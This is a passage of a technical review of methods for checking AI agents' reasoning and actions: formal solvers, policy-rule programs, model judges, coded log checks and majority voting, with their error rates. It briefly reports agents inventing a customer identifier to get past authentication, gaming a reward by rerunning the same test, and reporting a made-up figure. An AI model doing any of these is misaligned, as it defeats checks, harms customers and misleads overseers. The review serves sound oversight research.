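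Some of the accuracy gains are large. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 54.27% to 79.90% on the ProofWriter puzzles. Across all eight datasets, the average share of its answers that were both right and fully verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%.

### When verified steps and right answers part

On LogiQA, a set of questions about arguments in short passages, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46.26% to 16.05%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.93% to 54.55%. Those accuracy figures correspond to 109 and 96 right answers out of 176, so chance may explain part of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on QASC, a set of science questions, where unverified steps fell from 44.65% to 16.30% and accuracy from 84.93% to 75.34%.

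The last two columns show how many steps passed in GPT-4o-mini's traces with right answers and in those with wrong answers, calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | LogicTrack | Accuracy | Verified steps, right answers | Verified steps, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Off | 54.27% | 74% | 49% |
| ProofWriter | On | 79.90% | 80% | 61% |
| LogiQA | Off | 61.93% | 55% | 51% |
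| LogiQA | On | 54.55% | 82% | 86% |

On ProofWriter, a high share of verified steps is still a sign that the answer is right. On LogiQA with LogicTrack on, wrong answers have slightly more verified steps than right ones, so a user could not use verified steps to tell them apart. Accuracy weighted by verified steps still rose from 34.33% to 44.98%, so anyone who looked only at that measure would miss the problem.

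One likely reason is that a step can be valid without helping to answer the question. In a trace printed in *LogicTrack*, the model is asked whether Sally is bitter and correctly derives that she is not opaque. A model that has to produce steps a solver will accept may write more of these safe inferences. It may also drop a good argument that is hard to translate.

Hu and colleagues found a similar split when they trained models on about 6,000 traces, many of which included a mistake and its correction. The trained Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.1% of questions correctly without a solver, compared with 56.8% for the original model with LogicTrack. But the trained model scored lower on accuracy weighted by verified steps, at 39.2% compared with 47.2%. A developer who mainly wants right answers might therefore use the solver only to produce training data, while one who needs a record that an auditor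 can check would also run it when the model is in use.

### interwhen: checking without a fixed step format

LogicTrack prescribes the form of every step, whereas *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Microsoft Research, lets the model reason in its own way. An earlier version of *interwhen*, by Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, still prompted the model to use a custom format that a program could parse.

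Before the agent starts, a strong model reads the policy for the task and writes a small program for each rule. In the τ²-bench shop, for instance, the refund for a cancelled order must go to the original payment method. The program for this rule compares the refund's destination with the payment source.

During the run, ordinary code reads such values from tool calls. When the values appear in prose, such as the moves made so far through a maze, the system copies the trace and prompts the same model to list them in the copy while the original run continues. If a check fails, the system discards everything written since the copy and resumes from that point with feedback. Tool calls that change data have to wait for the check to finish. The system allows five corrections and then returns "No solution".

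The table shows results for Qwen3-30B on the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The token counts include the checks.

| Rules in use | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Rules from the policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Also rules drawn from past runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| Also a check for expected tool calls | 87.7% | 97% |

The policy alone accounts for only ten points of the gain. Bhat and colleagues found the other rules by studying a few runs, or by having a small model predict which tool calls a request would need. In one case the policy allowed adding up to 2 GB of data, but the task required exactly 2 GB. A rule requiring the exact amount comes from the benchmark's definition of a correct answer, so developers can't count on the same gain on their own service until they have studied its failures.

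Bhat and colleagues also compared checks during the run with a check on the final answer alone, using the same verifiers and up to four attempts. On maze questions, accuracy was 97.9% with checks during the run and 88.8% with the final check, but checking during the run used a third more tokens. The final check seems to have rejected almost nothing, because that version used no more tokens than a single unchecked run. A program can test every move in a maze, but it has little to test in the final answer, which is one of four options. On arithmetic puzzles, where a program can check the final equation, both methods reached 99.5%. Checking during the run used 69% as many tokens as an unchecked run, while the final check used 106%.

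### Self-auditing before the agent commits

Many tasks have neither a written policy nor premises that a solver can use. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, have the agent's own model audit its reasoning before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory. Their system, SAVER, works as follows:

1. The model drafts four traces under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or starting from assumptions.
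2. The system picks two drafts, favouring ones with different structures so that they are less likely to share a mistake.
3. An audit looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. For each fault it records the step and a condition that a repair must meet.
4. The model edits only the faulty steps, and the audit runs again, for up to ten rounds.

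In one example, a draft estimates an arena's capacity as 3,700 because similar arenas hold 3,500 to 4,000 people. The audit flags the guess, and the repair replaces it with a figure from a retrieved source.

Yuan and colleagues say they test faithfulness, but they define it as support from the evidence and earlier steps, which is closer to validity. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, 81.4% of SAVER's traces with Llama-3.1-8B had no detected fault, compared with 24.9% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 36.7% for a debate between several copies of a model. Accuracy was 43.7% for SAVER, 38.3% for step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for debate.

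Without the repair stage, only 33.7% of SAVER's traces were free of detected faults, but accuracy was 44.0%. Repair therefore greatly reduced the share of traces with detected faults but barely changed accuracy. The same audit guides the repairs and scores the traces, so a rewording that passes the audit counts as an improvement whether or not the reasoning is sounder. SAVER also takes a lot of computation, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs four drafts and two audits before any repair begins.

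*VReAct* (2026) cites earlier findings that self-checking without outside feedback lowers accuracy. Its design puts the checker outside the agent's loop, where a controller stops the agent after a rejection and has it redo only the part that failed.

### Training an agent to use the solver

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to do the formal work itself. The agent writes a program for Z3, reads the result, fixes errors and tries again until it is ready to answer.

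A program that runs without errors still proves nothing if its premises contradict each other, because any claim follows from contradictory premises. Ganguly and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if its premises can all be true together. For training, they sampled many runs from a teacher model and kept those with a correct answer and a meaningful program based on the question. In a second stage, they trained their model to prefer these runs to failed runs and to runs that reached the correct answer with weak formal support.

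They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, training had these effects:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per attempt | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Problems solved on all four attempts | 64.1% | 91.7% |
| Solver calls per attempt | 4.10 | 2.52 |
| Tokens per attempt | 18,970 | 12,720 |
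| Solver calls that ended in an error | 41.3% | 19.0% |

On 180 held-out problems from six harder sets, the share solved on all four attempts rose from 39.5% to 74.3%. A model with 27 billion parameters had little room to improve, and its success rate per attempt on the full set rose from 99.1% to 99.5%.

The improvement depends on learning to use the solver. On five difficult benchmarks, a model trained on the full runs solved 40.9% of problems on all four attempts, compared with 12.6% for a model trained only on the final answers. But the agent also chooses what to formalize, and Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can certify that a program preserves the question's meaning.

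### How these checks fail

Checking an agent while it works can interrupt it needlessly, because checkers sometimes reject valid steps. Althoubi's verifier for shell commands rejects 95.8% of invalid commands and 10.0% of valid ones. Four in five commands in the benchmark were invalid, so false alarms made up a small share of the rejections. If only 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the verifier would, at the same rates, reject about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones, and two in three rejections would be needless. To avoid this, Althoubi blocks a command only if it has bad syntax or calls a program that does not exist, and gives a warning if a command-line option is doubtful. The two blocking tests caught half of the errors and rejected no valid commands.

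LogicTrack's average threshold can also cause needless backtracking. If the first two steps scored 0 but went forward after repeated failures, a perfect third step would raise the average only to 0.33, and the system would send that step back too.

Needless feedback can do more harm than the check prevents. Bhat and colleagues model a run as moving between two states, compliant and in violation. If *a* is the chance that a compliant run stays compliant at the next step, and *b* is the chance that a run in violation recovers, the long-run share of time in compliance is:

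b / (b + 1 − a)

For example, a strong model that slips on 2% of steps and has a 40% chance of recovering at each step after a slip would be compliant 95% of the time. Adding a verifier that catches 80% of violations, with feedback that fixes half of those it catches, would raise *b*, the chance of recovery, to 0.48 and compliance to 96%. But suppose the verifier also objects to 10% of compliant steps, and the model goes wrong after 30% of these objections. Then *a*, the chance of staying compliant, would fall to 0.952 and compliance to 91%, which is lower than without the verifier.

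Vague rules make false alarms more likely. One safety benchmark's policy included warnings such as not to call tools before having the necessary information. On that benchmark, *interwhen* raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

An agent can also pass a check without serving the check's purpose. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small models on τ-bench with a safety layer that blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully. In many of the tasks completed unsafely, the model had invented a customer identifier to get past authentication. Comparing the identifier with what the customer wrote could catch this, but checking only that one is present would not. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of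 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution that the finding needs replication because it rests on this one study.

The delay depends mostly on whether code or a model does the checking. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that running code takes microseconds, while a model judge takes seconds and uses tokens. Althoubi's checks take about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the program has read a tool's help text. If a judge took five seconds per check, checking every step of a 40-step run would add more than three minutes, and checking only three actions that change data would add 15 seconds. Running the checks in parallel with the agent, as *interwhen* does, avoids the delay except for actions that change data.

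## Checking steps with a model as judge

Solvers and policy rules can check only some of an agent's steps. No formula can determine whether a search was worth making, or whether a web page supports the sentence the agent wrote about it. Developers use a language model to judge steps like these.

### How developers make a step grader

Developers train a process reward model on labelled steps to predict the labels of new ones. The name comes from using the model's scores to reward another model for good steps during training. Developers can instead give a general-purpose model the run and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and have it return a label or score for each step. This needs no training data, but developers still need some labelled runs to measure how often the judge is wrong.

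Step labels were first used for mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer. Both methods produced about equally accurate answers, but getting sound steps required feedback on the steps. A year later Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of about 75,000 model-written solutions, and showed that verifiers trained on step labels were better than those trained on outcome labels. Later benchmarks such as ProcessBench narrowed the task to finding the earliest wrong step.

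A model that grades plain reasoning well can be worse at grading tool calls. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on scientific problems. GPT-5-Mini did nearly as well as the paper's trained process reward model on steps without a tool call, but much worse on steps with one.

### Human labels for 1,000 agent runs

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, built a test for judges of tool-using agents. They took 200 tasks from four benchmarks, covering web research, function calls and customer service, and had five models attempt each task. People then labelled all 8,509 steps in the 1,000 runs, where a step is one message from the agent, including any tool call. Each step got one of three labels:

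- +1 if it is right and moves the task forward;
- 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as a request for a valid page that fails to load;
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool result or breaking a policy.

Once a step is wrong, every later step also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that the mistake does not affect. Suppose an agent reads 12 May as 12 June, searches for June flights and picks the cheapest. The search and the choice are competent, but both get −1. If the agent then corrects the date, that step gets +1. The labels therefore measure whether a step helped with the task, which is a stricter test than whether it follows from the step before.

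Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.767. The annotators could consult labels from three models, which may have swayed them. Other annotators relabelled 100 runs without that help and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so any effect was probably small.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges with the same rubric. The last column below shows how often each judge named the same first wrong step as the annotators, or agreed with them that there was none.

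| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First wrong step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking mode | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 40.2% |

By the published proportions, about 63% of all steps are +1, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63% on the first measure. Eight of the eleven Qwen and Llama models scored below this baseline. Newer models are now available and probably do better.

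The best closed model and the best open one both tend to accept too many steps by labelling them +1. They are least accurate on neutral steps, which they often label +1. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so these errors have little effect on overall accuracy.

Part of the difficulty is that the value of a search often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use the result, but under the rubric, the judge should consider only what the agent knew at the time. Whether a step is neutral or wrong also depends on earlier steps. Requesting a page that fails to load is neutral, but requesting it again in the same way is usually an error. A developer who stops the agent at every −1 needs a judge that can distinguish neutral steps from wrong ones, because otherwise ordinary exploration will be interrupted.

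Long runs are harder to judge. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13.

Even imperfect step labels can help to choose between runs. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a web research benchmark. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, taking the first attempt it considered successful gave 56.6% right answers. Using its step labels to choose among the attempts it considered successful gave 64.2%, but only 50.9% without the rule about dependent steps. A weaker judge did slightly better without that rule. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so they correspond to 30, 34 and 27 right answers.

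Training a model on the labels from 800 of the runs also raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

### Process and outcome for agents that use a screen

The benchmark covers only agents that work through text. Computer-use agents click and type in ordinary programs, and their runs consist largely of screenshots. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses *CUAStepBench* for testing, a set of such runs across 177 applications in which humans labeled every step.

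Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe how they raised their judge's agreement with people from almost none to a kappa of about 0.7 over 32 experiments. Their system, the Universal Verifier, gives two verdicts. The process score is the share of rubric points the agent earned for how it worked. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

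By the team's account, better rubrics produced about half of the improvement. These were the main changes:

- The model writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. When one call did both jobs, the model wrote criteria to fit what the agent had done.
- The rubric includes only what the user asked for. An earlier version penalised agents for leaving out ticket details and links that nobody had requested.
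- A mistake costs points once. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up the net worth of the man it had chosen.
- For each criterion, the system selects the most relevant screenshots, where other judges look at all of them together or only at the last few.
- The system scores the run with and without the screenshots and compares the results to find invented claims. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement that its source gave as 2.8%.

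This system penalizes an error only once, whereas *AgentProcessBench* gives −1 to every step that depends on the error, so scores from the two systems are not comparable. A single penalty measures the agent's performance more fairly, while marking the dependent steps shows developers how much of the run they can still use.

The table shows each judge's kappa with human labels when all three run on GPT-5.2. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier judges. The team labelled 140 runs itself, and annotators from an outside company labelled another 106.

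| Judge | Outcome, team's labels | Outcome, outside labels | Process, team's labels | Process, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| WebJudge | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The team tuned the Universal Verifier on its own 140 runs, so the outside labels are the better test. On those labels, the verifier still has a large advantage in judging outcomes but is only slightly ahead of WebVoyager in judging process. It wrongly accepted 8% of failed outcomes and 20% of poor processes. It also rejected 31% of successful outcomes, so a developer would see good runs sent back for review.

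Agreement on process is lower partly because people themselves disagree about it. Two annotators working without the verifier's output reached a kappa of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. When they scored process on a scale and the team counted 0.8 or more as a pass, kappa was 0.36. Their scores differed by 0.21 on average, so two people with similar opinions could easily fall on opposite sides of 0.8. A user's goal is usually either met or not, but deciding whether an agent gave up too early or faced an obstacle beyond its control takes judgement. Reading the verifier's reasoning only reduced the number of runs where the annotators disagreed on process from 29 to 28 out of 106.

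Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcome labels, this depends on whether the annotators had read the verifier's reasoning. The verifier's kappa with their labels was 0.39 before they read it and 0.63 after. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators had clearly overlooked real errors, as one explained in detail, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

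### Whether judges notice broken and missing steps

Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know where each one is. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions from PRM800K in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step in each with a plausible step that does not follow, for example by turning an addition into a subtraction. In separate copies, they deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps.

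*C2-Faith* tests the logic of the text, despite its name. Mittal and Arike count a trace as faithful if each step follows and no essential step is missing. Editing a finished solution doesn't show how the model originally found the answer. A judge with a perfect score could still approve the trace in which a model copies 30 from the prompt and then writes a textbook derivation. Detecting that kind of unfaithfulness with a judge requires a different test.

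The judges first saw a single step with the steps before it, then a whole solution in which they had to find the error. A judge raises a false alarm when it flags the original, undamaged text.

| Judge | Replaced step caught | False alarms, single step | Error located in whole solution | False alarms, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
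| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most replaced steps partly because it flagged so many steps overall. On whole solutions, o4-mini reported an error in 94.2% of the damaged ones but also in 40.4% of the intact ones. If half the solutions in a batch were damaged, three in ten of its error reports would be false. When the judges reported an error, they tended to place it too early.

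Steps written in words were harder to check than steps written in symbols. The replaced steps that o4-mini accepted contained far fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. Agents write mostly prose, so judges may be less accurate on agent runs than they were in these tests.

The judges had even more trouble detecting missing steps. They scored how completely each solution showed its reasoning, from 0 to 4. Their average scores were 3.8 to 3.9 with 10% of the middle steps deleted, and still 2.9 to 3.3 with 70% deleted. GPT-4.1, when shown the full solution and the deleted steps, gave a reference score of 2.2 for the 70% case. This reference is not independent, because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges. Even without it, a drop of less than one point is small when most of the middle steps are missing.

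### How false alarms add up over a run

A modest error rate per step becomes a large one per run. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps and its mistakes are independent. It passes all 20 steps of a correct run with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that it flags the run is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To flag only 5% of correct 20-step runs, the judge could flag no more than about one good step in 390.

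If the judge returns a score, the developer can raise the threshold for flagging a step. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% of good steps but lowers the share of wrong steps caught from 90% to 70%. The table applies both settings to 100 runs of 20 steps each, where 25 of the runs contain one wrong step.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs flagged, out of 75 | 48 | 14 |
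| Runs with an error flagged, out of 25 | 24 | 19 |
| Share of flagged runs that contain an error | 33% | 58% |
| Runs with an error that pass | 1 | 6 |

The high threshold avoids 34 needless reviews but lets five more bad runs through. It is the better choice if a person can review only a few runs and errors do little harm, but not if an error means a wrong payment.

A judge that goes through a run step by step still rejects 64% of correct runs when asked for only the first error, because a single flag is enough to reject a run. Stopping at the first flag also means that a false alarm can keep the judge from reaching a real error later in the run. If the error is at step 15, the judge reaches it without a false alarm only 49% of the time.

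A judge that reads the whole run at once and either names the first error or reports none makes one decision instead of 20. The solutions in *C2-Faith* had a median of 13 steps. If o4-mini judged each step separately, with a 10.4% false alarm rate and independent mistakes, it would flag about 76% of correct solutions of that length. When it read them whole, it flagged 40.4%. For GPT-4.1 the figures are 79% and 54.9%. Judging the whole solution at once therefore produces fewer false alarms, but still far too many for automatic rejection.

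A judge's false alarms on different steps may not be independent. A judge that misunderstands one policy may flag many steps in the same run and none in others. If it flags 5% of correct steps, the share of correct 20-step runs with at least one false alarm could range from 5%, if it flags every step in those runs, to 100%, if it flags one step in each run. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on whole runs that they know to be correct.

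### Trading false acceptances against false rejections

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove how much a verifier gains from being allowed a few false acceptances. In their setup, the verifier receives one trace at a time, marks the first wrong step or accepts the trace, and is then given the right answer. It makes a false acceptance if it marks a step too late or accepts a faulty trace, and a false rejection if it marks a step too early. The verifier starts with a set of candidate rules for what counts as a valid step and has to find the one that is always right.

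In the simplest example, there are *n* possible steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each candidate rule rejects a different one. A verifier that may never accept a wrong step has to reject every step it has not yet learned is correct. In the worst case, it makes *n* − 1 false rejections before only one candidate is left. If it may make one false acceptance, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one, which identifies the rule. With 1,000 candidates, allowing one false acceptance cuts the worst case from 999 mistakes to 1.

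The general result concerns the smallest number of mistakes, *m*, that a verifier can guarantee not to exceed if it may make at most *k* false acceptances. Balcan and colleagues define a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that equals *m* exactly for any set of candidate rules. For *n* rules, *m* can be no larger than the largest whole number that satisfies:

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ *n*

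Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. With a million rules, the limit is 999,999 mistakes if the verifier may make no false acceptances, 1,413 if it may make one and 181 if it may make two. Some sets of rules are much easier. In certain puzzles, for instance, the verifier can learn the legal moves one by one and avoid false acceptances altogether without making more mistakes overall.

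A verifier lets an agent retry each step until an attempt passes. Without one, a model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes 20 right steps in a row about once in a million attempts. Balcan and colleagues show that, with retries, false acceptances determine how often the system returns a wrong trace, while false rejections mainly make it answer "I don't know" more often.

This argument favours a strict verifier, but it assumes that the model still has a fair chance of producing a correct step after a false rejection. In the model of Bhat and colleagues, needless objections caused a good agent to make new errors, and a strict verifier could make the run worse. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate rules is always right and that the verifier learns the truth after each trace. They show what a learning verifier can achieve, but don't provide an error rate for a prompted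 judge such as GPT-5.2.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on runs supervised by a perfect verifier can make many more false acceptances than one trained on the runs its own decisions produce. A perfect verifier makes no wrongful rejections, so its runs don't show what a model does after one.

### Facts that code should check

Many questions about an agent's run have an exact answer in the records, and a judge only adds a chance of error. Code can settle the following:

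| Question | Record to check |
|---|---|
| Did the agent confirm eligibility before it issued the refund? | Order of calls in the tool log |
| Did it refund the authorised amount? | Refund call and the earlier eligibility result |
| Did it repeat a failed call unchanged? | Consecutive entries in the tool log |
| Does the quoted sentence appear in the cited document? | Stored copy of that version of the document |
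| Did the booking go through? | Database after the run |

*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses checks of this kind to train an agent, with rewards based on the values and order of its calls to office software.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared coded rules with model judges on a simulated support desk, using 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. The eight rules caught every fault of four types, including skipped eligibility checks and wrong refund amounts, and raised no false alarms. They caught none of the other two types, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, or added an invented promise to its reply.

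A 14-billion-parameter judge that read every step also raised no false alarms and caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 18% of the invented promises. When the same model read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 33% of the correct runs. It could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, because the text it read was identical to that of the matching correct runs. It flagged 34 to 76% of these faults, depending on their type, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

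The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had a fault, only 55% of the judge's flags would be justified.

Coded rules can be too rigid. Mohammadi later added a rule that required a fixed sequence of tools. It caught all 50 cases of the wrong lookup, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other rules. A rule should require only the order that matters, such as checking eligibility before issuing a refund, and leave the agent's other lookups unrestricted.

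The evidence favours code for checking rules about forbidden actions. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a judge with coded rules that search the tool calls and the services' own logs. Any match sets the run's score to zero. A judge working alone missed 44% of the safety violations that the combined system found. The combined system may not have found every violation, so the judge may have missed more. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges of coding agents' runs. They agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide whether it had obeyed its instructions when this meant following every action through a long log.

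An agent in training may also learn to score well with the judge without doing the task better. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets credit for repeated attempts at a fix and just reruns the same test. The paper adds coded checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only lower the agent's reward, so the agent can't earn extra reward by satisfying them.

Code should do all the checks it can before the judge does the rest. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) follows this order for citations. A program first confirms that the quotation matches the source text, at the stated position and in the right version. The judge then assesses whether the quotation supports the claim. In NIST's probes, the judge also assesses whether the agent left out part of the source's message and whether the source is strong enough for the claim.

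The records have to come from the tools and services, because an agent's own account may be wrong. They also have to be complete, because a missing entry could mean either that the agent skipped a check or that the logging failed. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes that a verifier abstain in such cases, so that missing evidence never counts as a pass. If a judge approves a run that code has rejected, *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends investigating and letting the rejection stand in the meantime.

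## Repeating the work and comparing results

Solvers and judges look for errors in a single run. Developers can also use redundancy, which means having the work done more than once and comparing the results. This needs no answer key, and it catches mistakes that vary from run to run but not those that occur in every run.

### Ways to repeat a task

Developers can repeat a task in four ways:

- run one model several times, with enough randomness that the runs differ;
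- run several different models;
- use different methods, such as adding up invoices in one run and querying the accounts database in another;
- have one agent review another agent's work.

The simplest way to repeat the work is to run the same model again. Different models and methods are less likely to make the same mistake, but they take more work to set up.

Numbers and multiple-choice answers are easy to compare. With prose, the comparison software first has to detect that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are the same answer. Two programs can do the same thing with different code, so developers compare them by running both on the same inputs. Comparing the steps of two runs is harder, because they can take different routes to the same answer, but it shows where the runs diverge.

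### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each run has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. A majority of five fails if at least three runs are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three of the five runs are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The vote therefore fails 5.8% of the time if all the wrong runs give the same answer. If their answers differ, the right answer can win with only two votes.

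Errors are often not independent, because an ambiguous question or a gap in the training data can mislead every run. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of this. With some probability all runs share one outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they are independent. If that probability is 0.3, the vote fails 10.1% of the time:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.058 = 0.101

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, so no number of runs brings the failure rate below 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

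The timing of the vote also matters. Suppose each step of a task is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. A run of 100 steps then succeeds only 37% of the time. If five independent runs vote at the end, the majority is right only 26% of the time, because most runs are wrong. If they vote after every step, all 100 steps are right 99.9% of the time. That falls to 74% if, on 30% of steps, the runs are all right or all wrong together. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step puzzle without an error by voting on each step.

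Choosing the most common answer across runs can give the right answer even when most runs are wrong, if the wrong answers differ enough from each other. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of runs grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

### How many votes correlated runs are worth

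Let *p* be the chance that a run is wrong and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two runs. In the shared-outcome model, *r* is the probability that the runs share an outcome. The variance of the number of wrong votes has two parts. Each of the *N* runs adds *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

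variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

For independent runs the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Correlated runs therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between runs (*r*) is 0.3, five runs are worth 2.3 independent votes, and adding more runs can't raise that above 1/*r*, or 3.3. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand runs are worth only about ten votes, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were worth 1.6 votes.

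The effective number measures how much the vote varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Anchan and Sen prove that with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.3, the failure rate of a very large vote can be anywhere from 0 to about 35%. The table shows three calculated cases with that error rate and correlation.

| Where the errors fall | Five runs fail | Very many runs fail |
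|---|---|---|
| All runs share one outcome on 30% of tasks | 10.1% | 6% |
| Each run is wrong 44% of the time on 45% of tasks, and never on the rest | 17.7% | 0% |
| Each run is wrong 51% of the time on a third of tasks, and 4.5% of the time on the rest | 17.3% | 33% |

In the second case, the right answer is slightly more common than the wrong one on the hard tasks, so the vote eventually settles on it as runs are added. In the third, the wrong answer is more common, so adding runs makes the vote less accurate. A developer who knows only the error rate and the correlation can't tell these cases apart, so it is safer to test the vote itself on tasks with known answers.

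### A claim to tolerate almost any correlation

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a task into small actions, runs each one several times on cheap models and takes the most common answer. The paper reports that the system meets the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million, even though each model is wrong 5% of the time. It also claims that 11 runs could tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99. At that correlation the runs nearly always succeed or fail together, so 11 of them should do little better than one.

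The claim comes from an algebra mistake. Their bound on the failure rate is the shared-outcome formula, where *P* is the failure rate of the vote when errors are independent:

failure rate ≤ (1 − *r*) × *P* + *r* × *p*

To meet a target *T*, the right-hand side must be no larger than *T*. Solving for *r* gives:

*r* ≤ (*T* − *P*)/(*p* − *P*)

Patel and colleagues instead give (*p* − *T*)/(*p* − *P*), which equals 1 minus the correct limit. A result near 1 from their formula therefore means the system tolerates almost no correlation.

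With 11 runs, *P* is 5.8 per million, which misses the target of 3.4 even if errors are independent. With 13 runs, *P* is about 1 per million, and the bound allows a correlation of up to 0.00005. Unlimited runs would raise that maximum correlation only to 0.00007.

Patel and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 for a single model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of its output, and 0.08 across different model families. At 0.08, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The true rate could be lower, but the bound is no reason to expect 3.4 per million. The bound also doesn't hold for every kind of correlation. For five runs with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.3, it is 10.1%, but two of the cases in the table above fail more than 17% of the time.

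The rule for adding runs causes another problem. The system starts with five runs and adds more only if too few of them agree. Even if errors were independent, at least four of the first five runs would be wrong on about 30 questions per million. On a yes-or-no question, those wrong runs would agree, and the system would accept their answer without adding more runs.

### More runs or longer thinking

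Instead of running a model five times, a developer could run it once and let it think five times as long. Anchan and Sen compare the two options on the same budget. Longer thinking lowers the error rate only to a certain level, because some problems stay too hard for the model. More runs lower it only to the rate at which most runs get the same problem wrong. With a large enough budget, the option with the lower limit makes fewer errors.

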